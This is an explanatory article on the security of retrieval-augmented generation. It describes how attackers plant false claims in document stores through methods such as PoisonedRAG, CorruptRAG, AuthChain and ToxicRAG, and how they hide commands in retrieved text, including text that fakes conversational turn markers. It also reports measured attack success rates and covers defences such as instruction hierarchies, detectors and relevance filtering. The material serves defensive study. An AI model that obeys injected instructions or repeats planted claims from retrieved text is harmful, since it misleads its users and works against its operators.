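# Resistance of retrieval-augmented generation to poisoned documents, prompt injection and jailbreaks

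## How retrieval-augmented generation works and who can tamper with it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the input of a large language model, which then answers the question. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Web-search chatbots, customer-support assistants and tools that answer questions from a company's own files commonly use RAG. The model's answers therefore depend on documents written by other people, some of whom may want those answers to be wrong.

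### From a question to an answer

Suppose an employer sets up such an assistant to answer questions using its staff handbook. An employee asks how many days of unused holiday they can carry into next year. The answer in the handbook is five.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the handbook and everything else in the employer's document store (the corpus) into short passages called chunks. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that named the method. Commercial defaults are now longer. The default in *Vector Stores*, reference documentation from the AI developer OpenAI, is at most 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chunk, with an overlap of 400 tokens between chunks. Splitting can strip a passage of its context. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic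 give the example of a chunk from a financial filing that reports 3% revenue growth but names neither the company nor the quarter. A handbook chunk can lose its meaning in the same way if the heading that limits the five-day rule to one country's office ends up in the previous chunk.

An encoder, itself a small language model, then turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When the employee's question arrives, the encoder embeds it too. The retriever scores every chunk by how close its embedding is to the question's, usually by cosine similarity or a dot product, and returns the *k* highest-scoring chunks. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with a *k* of 5 or 10, and the search function in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide returns at most 10 results by default and up to 50 on request.

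Many production systems add a reranker at this point, as Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, describe. The retriever compares two embeddings that the encoder computed separately. A reranker reads the question and a candidate passage together, which is slower but more discerning, and passes on only the passages it scores highest. Software then pastes those passages into the prompt, beside the question and the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the model writes its answer. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, put the whole process in one line:

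$$a = G(q, R_k(q, K))$$

Here *K* is the corpus, *q* is the question, *R* is the retriever, *G* is the generator (the language model) and *a* is the answer. $R_k(q, K)$ is the set of *k* passages that the retriever picks from the corpus for that question. The formula leaves out the system prompt, which the operator controls and an attacker cannot change by tampering with the corpus.

Anyone who adds a document to *K* may change $R_k(q, K)$, and through it *a*, without changing *G* or *q*. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call this the central problem of the field and write that the attacker "need not touch the model or the user-visible prompt".

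### Two sources for one answer

A RAG system can draw an answer from two sources. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without a document. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Contextual knowledge comes from the retrieved passages in the prompt. For the holiday question, the model's parametric knowledge may well include the legal minimum and what employers commonly allow, but the five-day rule is only in the handbook, which the model never saw in training.

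Lewis and colleagues designed RAG so that documents would influence the model's answers. They argued that a model on its own cannot easily extend or revise what it knows, gives little insight into where an answer came from, and sometimes makes facts up. With a corpus, the employer can change the assistant's answer by editing one page, without any retraining, and the employee can look up the page. RAG was also more accurate. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people had typed into Google, the 2020 system gave exactly the reference answer 44.5% of the time, using a generator with 400 million parameters. A model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval managed 34.5%. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the RAG system still got 11.8% of those questions right by drawing on what its generator had learned in training.

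Zhurekbay and colleagues note that later models, which developers train to follow instructions, also often go with a retrieved passage that contradicts what they learned if it is coherent and sounds authoritative, though stronger and more recent models may resist more. This is the right behaviour when the documents are genuine. If the employer cut the allowance from ten days to five last month, the model should follow the newest page. But the model has only the text to go by, and a forged update can read exactly like a genuine one.

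### Who can write to the corpus

Security researchers start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The capability that matters here is being able to modify documents or web pages that the model reads while it is running, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls "resource control". How hard it is for an attacker to gain this capability depends almost entirely on the corpus.

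Tampering can be very easy on the open web. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied systems that run many web searches and write a report. Across 176 questions, 17 to 23% of the addresses that the open-source systems retrieved were pages the public can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions on a topic. The researchers then simulated an attack by altering search results on their way to the system, without changing the live pages. In runs where the search engine returned the altered text, adding as few as 13 words to one page got the attacker's chosen product or business into 38 to 51% of reports.

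For Wikipedia specifically, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents.

Page owners may also plant instructions themselves. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems and confirmed 12,075. Site operators had placed 80.6% of these. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties supply to a platform, such as job postings, and only 1.8% were in user comments. Roughly one page in 124,000 was affected, but the search could find only wordings close to its list of known phrases, so the true figure is higher by an unknown amount.

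Inside a company, the people who could tamper with documents include an employee with editing rights on the wiki, a contractor who uploads a file, and a supplier whose documentation the company imports. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that a retrieval library such as FAISS does not track who owns a document or who may write one, so the surrounding system has to make any such check. Email is even more exposed, because anyone who has the victim's address can add a message to the mailbox that an assistant searches. NIST describes an assistant built into a mail program that reads a malicious message and follows its instructions to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list.

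Most attack research assumes that the attacker can write to the document store, which Zhang and colleagues object is often unrealistic for private or curated stores. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which tests an attack of this kind, leaves open whether any particular deployment grants such access. The objection seems right, and it means that the success rates in this literature apply only once the attacker's text is in the store. If the store contains only a handbook that two people in the personnel department can edit, it is hard to poison. Adding a shared drive and a support inbox to the same index makes it much easier to poison, and employers may not notice the change in risk.

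*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) considers an attacker who rewrites passages after the retriever has chosen them, for instance through a compromised cache. The attacker's text doesn't have to rank well in the search, but the attacker usually needs access to the operator's own systems.

### What the attacker knows, and how much they can add

Researchers classify attackers by what they know about each component. A white-box attacker has the component's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a publicly released retriever. A black-box attacker does not, and a grey-box attacker falls between the two. Papers define these labels differently. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a black-box attacker can send questions to the retriever and see what it returns, whereas Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker cannot query it.

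The attacker's knowledge of the question matters at least as much. The usual attacker picks a target question and a wrong answer in advance. With a staff handbook, such questions are easy to predict, since employees ask about holiday every December. *MIRAGE* (2025) instead assumes an attacker who does not know the users' questions or even their topics, and knows nothing about the corpus, the retriever or the model. Nearly all these threat models assume that the attacker cannot alter the question, and *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states this explicitly.

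The remaining variable is how many texts the attacker can plant. Zou and colleagues obtained their main results with five per question in a corpus of millions, while more recent work tends to allow only one. Zhurekbay and colleagues also limit that text to 100 words, about the length of a wiki paragraph. A large corpus offers little protection, because the model receives only the *k* passages that reach the prompt. If *k* is 10, six planted passages that rank well form a majority, and ten displace all the genuine ones. *TriShieldRAG* notes that some of its layered defences can fail when planted passages form a majority.

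### Three kinds of interference

Contextual interference occurs whenever retrieved text makes the answer worse than it would be without that text. An outdated page can cause it without any attacker, but attackers can also cause it in three different ways.

In knowledge poisoning, the planted text only makes a false claim about the topic a user asks about. For example, someone adds a page to the company wiki falsely stating that staff may carry over twelve days of leave, and the assistant repeats the figure to everyone who asks.

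Someone could upload a document with a command, written in white text on a white background, to direct staff to an outside website for their payslips. If the assistant obeys that command while answering a question about holiday, this is indirect prompt injection. NIST explains that it is possible because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

A model that would refuse to tell an employee how to disable the safety guard on a workshop press may comply when the prompt also contains pages from a maintenance manual. Retrieved text can weaken safety behaviour in this way even if it is true and not phrased as a command. Tran and colleagues cite work in which adding retrieval lowered refusal rates even when the retrieved information was accurate.

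Deliberately causing that last result, where a model produces content that its safety training should make it refuse, is called a jailbreak. Usage of the term varies. NIST defines jailbreaks as attacks by the system's own user, yet also lists jailbreaking among the techniques available to a third party who controls a document. One document can also combine several kinds of interference, such as a false holiday rule followed by an order to ignore all other pages. The distinctions still matter because a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another. For example, a model that has firmly learned the right answer to a question has some protection against a false claim about it, but that knowledge does not help determine whether the model should follow a command about payslips.

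### How researchers keep score

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked questions on which the attacker's aim is scored as met. For a false claim, that means the share of target questions to which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. The rate depends on how success is scored. Zhurekbay and colleagues count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response, so if that answer were "twelve days", the reply "one page says twelve days, but the handbook says five" would count as a successful attack.

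An answer can also be neither correct nor the one the attacker wanted, so ASR and accuracy need not add up to 100%. In one test by Yang and colleagues, on a system without a reranker, a simple disinformation attack left 23.2% of answers correct and turned 37.0% into the attacker's answer. The other 40% or so were neither. Only 33.4% of answers had been correct before the attack, so most of the system's errors were not caused by an attacker.

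Closed-book accuracy is how often the model answers correctly when it sees the question and no documents. The 34.5% that the 11-billion-parameter model scored in 2020 is an example. A system that discarded its documents would be left with this accuracy, which varies enormously with the question. A good model may do well on capital cities but can only guess at the employer's carry-over rule.

Abstention means declining to answer. The system in *In RAG We Trust?* is instructed to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". An assistant that abstained on every question would have an ASR of zero and would be useless, so a low ASR means little without a count of the questions the system still answered correctly. Some attackers also want abstention. Their attack succeeds if a planted text makes the assistant refuse ordinary questions about holiday, and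 it requires no false statement.

Finally, an attack's measured success rate depends on whether the attacker knew about the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Yang and colleagues found that a reranker trained only on harmless documents cut the success of one earlier attack from 85.8% to 3.0%. They then wrote passages to suit the reranker's preferences and used its parameters to alter about 1% of the text so that the passages ranked higher, which made the attack effective again. Zou and colleagues justify assuming a well-informed attacker by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its method secret. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested their attack against five defences without assuming that the attacker knew which one was running. The success rates that remained under those defences are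 best read as a lower bound, since an attacker who did know could have used the same document or a better one.

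## False claims planted in the corpus

Knowledge poisoning works only if the retriever selects the planted passage and the model then answers from it. The model must do this even if the prompt also contains genuine passages and the model could have answered correctly without retrieval.

### Two conditions that pull against each other

Zou and colleagues wrote these requirements down as two conditions when they designed PoisonedRAG, the attack that later researchers use as their point of comparison. In the notation of the previous section, let *p* be the planted passage and *a\** the answer the attacker wants:

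$$p \in R_k(q, K \cup \{p\}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad G(q, \{p\}) = a^*$$

The retrieval condition, on the left, requires *p* to be among the *k* passages that the retriever returns. The generation condition, on the right, requires the model to give the attacker's answer when *p* is the only passage in its context. In practice the context usually contains other passages too, so a *p* that meets both conditions can still fail to produce that answer.

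The conditions conflict because the retriever ranks text by its similarity to the question, and the most similar text is the question itself. A wiki page that only repeated "How many days of unused holiday can I carry over?" would rank at the top but wouldn't change the model's answer, because it contains no answer of its own. A fluent false statement about leave might change the model's answer if retrieved, but it could rank below the handbook's own chunk and never reach the model.

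Zou and colleagues got around this by writing each passage in two parts, one to mislead the model and one to get the passage retrieved. For the first part, they had GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, checked that a model shown only those words gave that answer, and tried again if it didn't. This took fewer than two attempts on average on Natural Questions. For the second, an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever puts the question in front of the claim. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can instead adjust the wording of this part until the whole passage's embedding is as close as possible to the question's.

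"PoisonedRAG" tested its attack on 100 factual questions, with a corpus of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. The system retrieved five passages for each question. Without an attack, it answered 70% of the questions correctly. When the attacker planted five passages per question, with no knowledge of the retriever, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the questions.

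They also tried each part separately. The question alone always reached the prompt but succeeded only 3% of the time. The claim alone made up about half of the retrieved passages and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the claim alone succeeded every time, probably because a claim that answers such a question has to mention most of the same things and so already ranks well. The two conditions therefore conflict more for some questions than for others.

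In one failed attack, the target question was what the CH3COO⁻ ion is called. The planted text mentioned in passing that chemists normally call it acetate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer. Zou and colleagues attribute failures like this to the model favouring what it learned in training, and suggest that attackers leave the correct answer out of the text. Some later attackers deliberately included the correct answer and had more success.

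### From five passages to one

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that planting five passages per question is unrealistic. In its check of 50 Natural Questions queries without an attack, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant for most queries. With so few relevant passages, five planted ones displace the correct information, so the model doesn't have to choose between the two. Planting that many also takes more effort and is easier to notice.

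Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded more often when more of the retrieved passages were planted. On Natural Questions, the ASR was 48% when one of the five retrieved passages was planted, 76% with two, and 84% with three. A single passage that merely states the false answer thus fails about half the time, and most work since then has tried to make one passage sufficient.

In CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the attacker plants a passage that names the true answer, dismisses it as outdated, and presents a false one as confirmed by the latest data. The genuine passages then look like examples of the outdated material. In a second version, a language model rewrites the planted text as an ordinary factual statement, intended to affect related questions as well. Across three datasets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the two versions had attack success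 rates of 84 to 98%. PoisonedRAG reached 52 to 83% when limited to one passage and no knowledge of the retriever.

Retrieving more genuine passages also helped much less against CorruptRAG, whose ASR stayed about the same when the retriever returned 30 passages instead of 5. A stronger version of this countermeasure, correct knowledge expansion, cut PoisonedRAG's ASR on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

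A CorruptRAG passage can resemble an indirect prompt injection because both push the model towards a particular answer, but it contains no command, which affects how well defences work. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a defence that warns the model against injected instructions, it lowered the ASR of a prompt injection attack from 78% to 63% but left that of the first version of CorruptRAG at 94%. They then used a language model as a detector, which caught 95% of the injections but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts. In the CorruptRAG test, it also wrongly flagged 20% of the clean texts.

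AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), is designed for questions that link several facts. A language model first identifies what is being asked, which people or things are named, and how they are related. It then writes a passage that covers all of this in one continuous chain of evidence. The passage therefore matches more of the question and looks more complete than genuine passages that each cover one link. The attacker also adds a recent date and a fabricated endorsement from a suitable institution.

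With one document per question, AuthChain's mean ASR across six models was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO (a set of real search queries with passages from the web) and 77.8% on Natural Questions. Leaving out either the chain of evidence or the endorsement lowered the ASR by about 18 percentage points on average. After three rounds of related dialogue, the ASR against GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA fell from 90% to 61%, perhaps because the earlier turns supported the correct answer.

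ToxicRAG, from September 2026, combines these ideas in a story. The attacker concedes what everyone used to accept, invents events that overturned it, and lists up to 15 bodies that supposedly agree on the new answer. Against the staff handbook, this would mean admitting that the carry-over allowance was five days, describing a policy review that never happened, and naming several committees that approved the result. *ToxicRAG* reports ASRs of 86 to 91% on Natural Questions, 74 to 80% on HotpotQA and 61 to 63% on MS MARCO. It also reruns the earlier attacks with one document each:

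| Attack | How the passage persuades | ASR in its designers' tests, one passage | ASR in *ToxicRAG*'s tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | States the false answer | 44–54% | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | Calls the true answer outdated | 85–97% | 55–77% |
| AuthChain | Adds a chain of evidence and an endorsement | 74–90% | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | Tells a story of changed knowledge and consensus | 61–91% | 61–91% |

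Each attack did better when its own designers tested it, though the tests differed in their models, prompts and how they judged success. I would put little weight on the ranking in the last column, because ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival was only 0 to 11 points, from single runs. Its ASR against Llama 3 8B was 88% in the main test on Natural Questions, but 71% in a later comparison of retrievers with the same model, the same retriever and nominally the same settings.

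The small size of the corpora is a bigger problem. The Natural Questions test used only 115 to 127 genuine passages and the HotpotQA test 200, whereas the full collections hold millions. All 100 planted documents went into the same index, so nearly half of the Natural Questions corpus was planted text, as was 47% of what the retriever returned. The MS MARCO test used 9,139 genuine passages. There, a planted document reached the model for only 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61 to 63%. The attack therefore nearly always succeeded once a planted document was retrieved, but retrieval would presumably be harder in a full-sized corpus. In a separate HotpotQA test with up to 100,000 genuine passages, ToxicRAG was less sensitive to corpus size than CorruptRAG, but that is still only about a fiftieth of the full collection. All four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters,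 and the researchers tested no defences.

### Shifting the answers on a whole topic

All of these attacks target a question that the attacker has guessed in advance, and they usually have little effect on other questions. Zou and colleagues poisoned a corpus without using the retriever's parameters, then tested it with 1,000 questions they had not targeted. Planted passages were retrieved for 0.3% of these questions and changed none of the answers. An attacker who wants to shift opinion on a subject needs a broader attack, because people will ask about the subject in many different ways.

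*FlippedRAG* (2025), an early attack on opinions, queried a RAG system to build a stand-in for its hidden retriever, then used the stand-in to find wording that would rank documents with the desired slant higher. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-FlipRAG*, extended the idea to whole topics. They took controversial subjects from the debate website ProCon.org and had GPT-4o write 40 questions users might ask about each. For each topic, they picked the five least relevant documents on the side they wanted to promote. A language model edited these to mention more of the subjects the questions covered, changing at most about a fifth of the text. They added a short machine-generated string to raise the documents' ranking further. With a popular open-source retriever, the share of the top three passages taking the attacker's side rose by 22 to 26 percentage points.

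The effect on the answers was smaller. A classifier scored each answer as opposed (0), neutral (1) or in favour (2). After the attack, scores differed from the originals by about 0.49 on average. But scores also varied by about 0.24 between runs with no attack, so the attack accounts for roughly 0.25, an eighth of the scale.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether this affects readers by having 54 students use either a clean system or a poisoned one. On a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), the clean group averaged 0.45 on whether people should become vegetarian, and the group whose system favoured vegetarianism averaged 0.61. On colonising space, the clean group averaged 0.76, and the group whose system argued against it averaged 0.59. These results suggest that poisoning can shift readers' opinions, but with 27 people in each group and a comparison between different people,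 they don't give a good estimate of how far one person's opinion would move.

Topic-FlipRAG may not require the attacker to write anything false, because the documents already argued for the side the attacker wants to promote. The attack misleads readers by changing which arguments they see, so a fact-checker would find little to correct. Falling back on the model's parametric knowledge is also less appealing here, because a question like whether people should become vegetarian has no correct closed-book answer.

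### Planted pages in deployed search products

In 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed that planting a false claim in a commercial product's answers, rather than in a laboratory system, can be easy. He published a fictional article naming himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs, and according to ProPublica, Google's AI and ChatGPT quickly repeated it. Anthropic's Claude did not, but Gizmodo was unsure whether it was better at detecting the false claim or just slower to pick up the page. When Gizmodo later put the question to Google's AI Overview, the summary shown with search results, the answer no longer mentioned Germain and said that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating.

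Germain's choice of subject made both conditions easy to meet. Probably few, if any, other pages ranked tech journalists by how many hot dogs they eat, so the retriever had little else to return, and the models were unlikely to have learned a competing answer in training. The case is better evidence about other obscure questions, such as the record of a small company or a local candidate, where there may also be only one page to find. It does not show that one blog post could change what Google's AI says about a well-documented fact.

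Companies already take advantage of this. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes a study of what ChatGPT cites when someone asks for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, it cited a post on a company's own website that ranked the company first and ten competitors below it. Some of these rankings may be fair, and the companies haven't hacked anything. Germain objects that the AI answer hides the conflict of interest. A search engine sends readers to the page, where they can see who wrote it, but a chatbot only sometimes shows a link.

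### An honest page that is wrong

Suppose a personnel officer updating the staff handbook accidentally types "15" instead of "5" for the number of leave days employees can carry over. The retriever returns the page and the model repeats the error, so both of Zou and colleagues' conditions hold, and employees are as badly misled as they would be by a deliberate attack. Under the definitions used here, this is contextual interference but not knowledge poisoning, because nobody placed the claim there to deceive.

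Errors without an attacker are probably far more common than those caused by attacks. ProPublica cites an analysis reported by *The New York Times* that found Google's AI Overviews accurate about nine times out of ten. At Google's scale, that means tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google says the analysis has "serious holes", and the figure does not separate errors caused by bad pages from those caused by the model misreading good ones.

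An experiment in *One Shot Dominance* suggests that an attacker can make a false claim much more persuasive than an honest mistake. The researchers took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents, and replaced the right answer with a wrong one in genuine documents, which is close to an honest mistake. When they mixed these with correct documents, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 17.9% of the time if half of the documents were correct, and 2.5% if three quarters were. Adding fabricated endorsements and recent dates to the wrong documents raised these figures to 55.5% and 46.1%.

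The plain errors did little to mislead GPT-4o because it also had correct documents and very likely knew the answers already. But the handbook assistant has only one page that gives the carry-over rule, and no model learned that rule in training, so a typing error on that page could do as much damage as the best attack.

A system also cannot protect itself by distrusting pages that sound authoritative. In the same paper, the researchers rewrote correct documents as complete chains of evidence, the structure that AuthChain uses for false ones. With equal numbers of correct and false documents, the average accuracy of three GPT models rose from 79.6% to 88.1%. A filter that penalised pages for citing institutions, giving dates and laying out evidence would remove some of the best documents in the corpus, because careful writers of true pages do the same.

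The two cases also call for partly different remedies. Restricting who may edit the handbook keeps out a saboteur but doesn't prevent mistakes by the personnel officer, who is supposed to edit it. Comparing the page with other passages, or with what the model learned in training, could in principle catch either kind of false claim, if there is something to compare it with. The officer will correct a mistake once an employee points it out, but an attacker whose page is removed can work out how it was detected and write another.

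## Instructions hidden in retrieved documents

An attacker can also plant an instruction instead of a claim, like the hidden command about payslips. This is called indirect prompt injection, whereas direct injection means typing the instruction into the chat. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the person asking the question, who may never see the planted instruction.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named the attack and demonstrated it on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant. They argued that once an application feeds a model arbitrary retrieved text and lets it call other software, an attacker can affect users remotely. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that they ran most of their experiments by hand. Their work therefore showed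 that the attack was possible but did not establish how often it would succeed.

### Why a model obeys a document

The model receives the system prompt, the holiday question and the handbook passages as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how to treat the text that follows them. Database software can avoid a similar problem by receiving the query and the user's input separately, so that it never runs the input as a command. Language models have no such separation, so an order in a handbook passage goes through the same computation as the operator's instructions.

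Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work either, because an employee may want the assistant to follow the steps in the expenses guide. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, and an attacker can fake evidence of both.

Injected commands are particularly effective when they fake the markers that separate conversational turns. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) inserted unrelated commands into short passages that a model was using to answer 694 questions. Llama 3.1 70B obeyed 37% of the commands when they were stated plainly and 97% when the inserted text imitated the end of one turn and the start of another.

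### Getting the command retrieved

These tests put the command straight into the model's context. In a RAG system, the retriever has to select it first, and a command to email a file has nothing in common with a question about holiday. Zou and colleagues' retrieval and generation conditions therefore conflict more for a command than for a false claim, which is at least about the right topic.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *HIJACKRAG*, built each planted text from three parts. The retrieval text is the target question itself, as in PoisonedRAG. The hijack text draws the model away from that question, and the instruction text states what it should do instead. The researchers took their hijack texts from a public competition that collected more than 600,000 prompts for manipulating language models. In their tests, the instruction was a harmless one to print a fixed phrase.

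The experiments used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five planted texts per question. With Llama 3 8B and no access to the retriever's parameters, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 97% on HotpotQA and 90% on MS MARCO. Without the retrieval text, the retriever never returned the planted passages and the attack always failed. Without the hijack text, the passages still took nearly every place in the prompt, but the model followed the planted instruction only 22 to 23% of the time, so an instruction alone was usually not enough, even against a small model from 2024.

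An attacker who had the retriever's parameters did slightly worse, at 80 to 84%. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that rewording the text to suit the retriever made it less natural, and so less effective on the model.

They also tried two simple countermeasures. Paraphrasing the user's question before the search lowered the attack success rate on HotpotQA only from 97% to 90%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five, which guarantees that at least half are genuine, left the rate at 69 to 88% across three models and three datasets. In the main tests, as in PoisonedRAG's, the five planted passages displaced nearly all the genuine ones, so those rates are a poor guide to how often an attacker who can plant only one passage would succeed.

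An attacker who can edit a page that already ranks well doesn't need to add text to get the instructions retrieved. A comment under a popular article or a line added to the leave page of an employee handbook might end up in the same chunk as the text that matches the question.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, answers questions by searching messages and uploaded files, both public and private. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could steer the assistant's answers by posting text in a public channel. The attacker needed no access to private channels, but the person asking might well have it, and the assistant could read both public and private channels. Slack AI was already deployed, though the paper does not mention any victims.

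Wang and colleagues also describe an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei that found hidden prompts in papers by researchers from 14 universities. The researchers had used white or tiny text to ask for a positive review, in case a reviewer gave the paper to a language model.

Most injections on the open web seem to be crude. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web and found mostly instructions that site operators had planted. They also tested whether models would follow these instructions, and compliance reached at most 8%, according to *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026). About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. A RAG operator could remove those with almost no effort by indexing only the visible text, but this would not remove instructions in white lettering.

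### A command, a claim, or both

Telling an assistant to answer "twelve days" is a command, while stating that staff may carry over twelve days is a claim. Whether a command is legitimate depends on who gives it, but a claim is true or false whoever writes it. Phan and colleagues distinguish poisoning, which changes the answer to the user's request, from injection, which changes the task.

Suppose a page on the company wiki falsely states that the leave allowance rose to twelve days in January, and tells anyone answering questions about leave to give the new figure and disregard earlier editions of the handbook. The page contains an instruction as well as a false claim, but a real personnel department might write the same kind of instruction for its own help desk.

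The page is both poisoning and injection, because its false figure and its instruction to repeat that figure can each produce the wrong answer alone. A reader who believes every statement but ignores instructions in documents would answer "twelve days", and so would one who checks every fact but follows those instructions. A defence that only deletes the instruction or only disproves the figure leaves the other in place.

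Even a clear command can be legitimate. Rai's example is an instruction to delete all previous output, which is normal in a disk utility's manual but suspicious in a news article.

### Marking retrieved text as data

The simplest defences only change the prompt. Yi and colleagues, who created an early benchmark for this attack called BIPIA, proposed adding a reminder not to follow instructions in the documents. Spotlighting puts delimiters around the retrieved text to mark it as data. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's question after the documents, so that the question comes last.

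Phan and colleagues compared such defences using five styles of attack. With Llama 3.1 70B, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 70% without a defence, 57% with spotlighting and 29% with sandwich prompting. Spotlighting reduced the success of plainly worded commands from 37% to 25% but made no difference to faked conversational turns, which still worked 97% of the time. With sandwich prompting, the ASR rose from 43% for short passages to 81% for contexts of about 4,000 words.

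All of these measures depend on the model's ability to follow instructions, which is also what the attacker exploits. The operator adds another instruction, but the model may still follow the attacker's instead.

### Training models to rank and resist instructions

Developers can teach the model which instructions take priority. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks anything that arrives through a tool or a document. They trained a model on examples where text of different ranks conflicts, teaching it to respond as if the conflicting lower-ranked text were absent.

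StruQ (short for "structured queries") makes the separation more explicit. It reserves special markers for the instruction and the data, and a program removes any imitations of them from the data before the model reads it. The developer also fine-tunes the model on examples with an instruction planted in the data, where the correct response addresses only the real request. SecAlign, by some of the same researchers, adds to each example a wrong response that obeys the planted instruction. Training makes the correct response more likely and the wrong one less likely.

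*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences, including Meta SecAlign (a later version of SecAlign), on AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that carry out tasks with tools. Meta SecAlign and two other leading defences, PIGuard and MELON, had low attack success rates (ASRs) against the benchmark's fixed attacks. An attacker that observes the results and revises its text raised the ASR against defences in this group to as much as 50%. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the strongest attack's ASR, averaged over all the defences, rose from 22% to 42%. The paper attributes this to training examples that cover too few of the strategies an attacker might try.

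### Detecting injected instructions

A detector is a separate program that checks the retrieved text before the model sees it. Simple detectors look for suspicious phrases. Rai trained a small language model, with about 0.5 billion parameters, to read both the question and the retrieved text and decide whether the text contains a malicious instruction. On 659 test examples, it caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless texts. ProtectAI's widely used public classifier caught 88.8% and wrongly flagged 7.0%. Meta's Prompt-Guard caught 90.0% but wrongly flagged 69.0%, which would make a handbook full of instructions to staff nearly unusable.

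Rai also built 120 pairs of texts that share a sentence, which is harmless in one text and malicious in the other. Rai's detector classified both texts correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's classifier and 18% for a phrase filter. But the text around the shared sentence also differs, so a detector could succeed without reading the question. On the full test set, hiding the question from Rai's detector lowered its catch rate only to 98.7%.

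The training and test examples came from the same generator, and Rai did not test an adaptive attacker. The one test on outside data used 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG, and the detector flagged two (0.7%). Before its training as a detector, the model had flagged 14.3%. As Rai points out, these passages contain no instructions for the detector to find.

A defense can also fail by removing too much text. In Phan and colleagues' tests, INDIRECT-PIA, a detector that also deletes the instructions it finds, cut the attack success rate to zero. But when the attack introduced its command through a natural change of topic, only 4% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers were correct, because the detector had deleted the evidence as well.

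### Keeping only the relevant text

MINE, which Phan and colleagues at Qualcomm published in November 2026, filters retrieved text by relevance without looking for attacks. It splits the passages into spans of about a sentence, keeps those most relevant to the question, and drops the rest, which may include the injected command. HijackRAG's designers had to surround a command unrelated to the question with other text so that it would be retrieved. Splitting the passages can separate the command from that text again.

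The program chooses the selection of spans with the highest score:

$$C^* = \arg\max_{C' \subseteq C}\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 - s(C')^2\right) - \alpha V(C')\right]$$

Here *C* is the set of all spans and *C′* is a possible selection. *s* is the cosine similarity between the question's embedding and the average embedding of the selection, so the first term is higher for more relevant selections. *V* measures how widely the selected spans scatter around their average, and α, which Phan and colleagues set to 0.4, controls the penalty for this scatter. They call the first term mutual information, but under their approximation it depends only on *s*.

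Trying every selection would take too long, since *n* spans have 2ⁿ possible selections. The program instead starts with equal weights for all spans, adjusts them in 20 small steps that increase the score, and keeps the top 5 spans, or 40 for long documents. For the holiday question, the sentence giving the five-day rule is close to the question and to other sentences about leave, while a command about payslips is further from both and loses weight.

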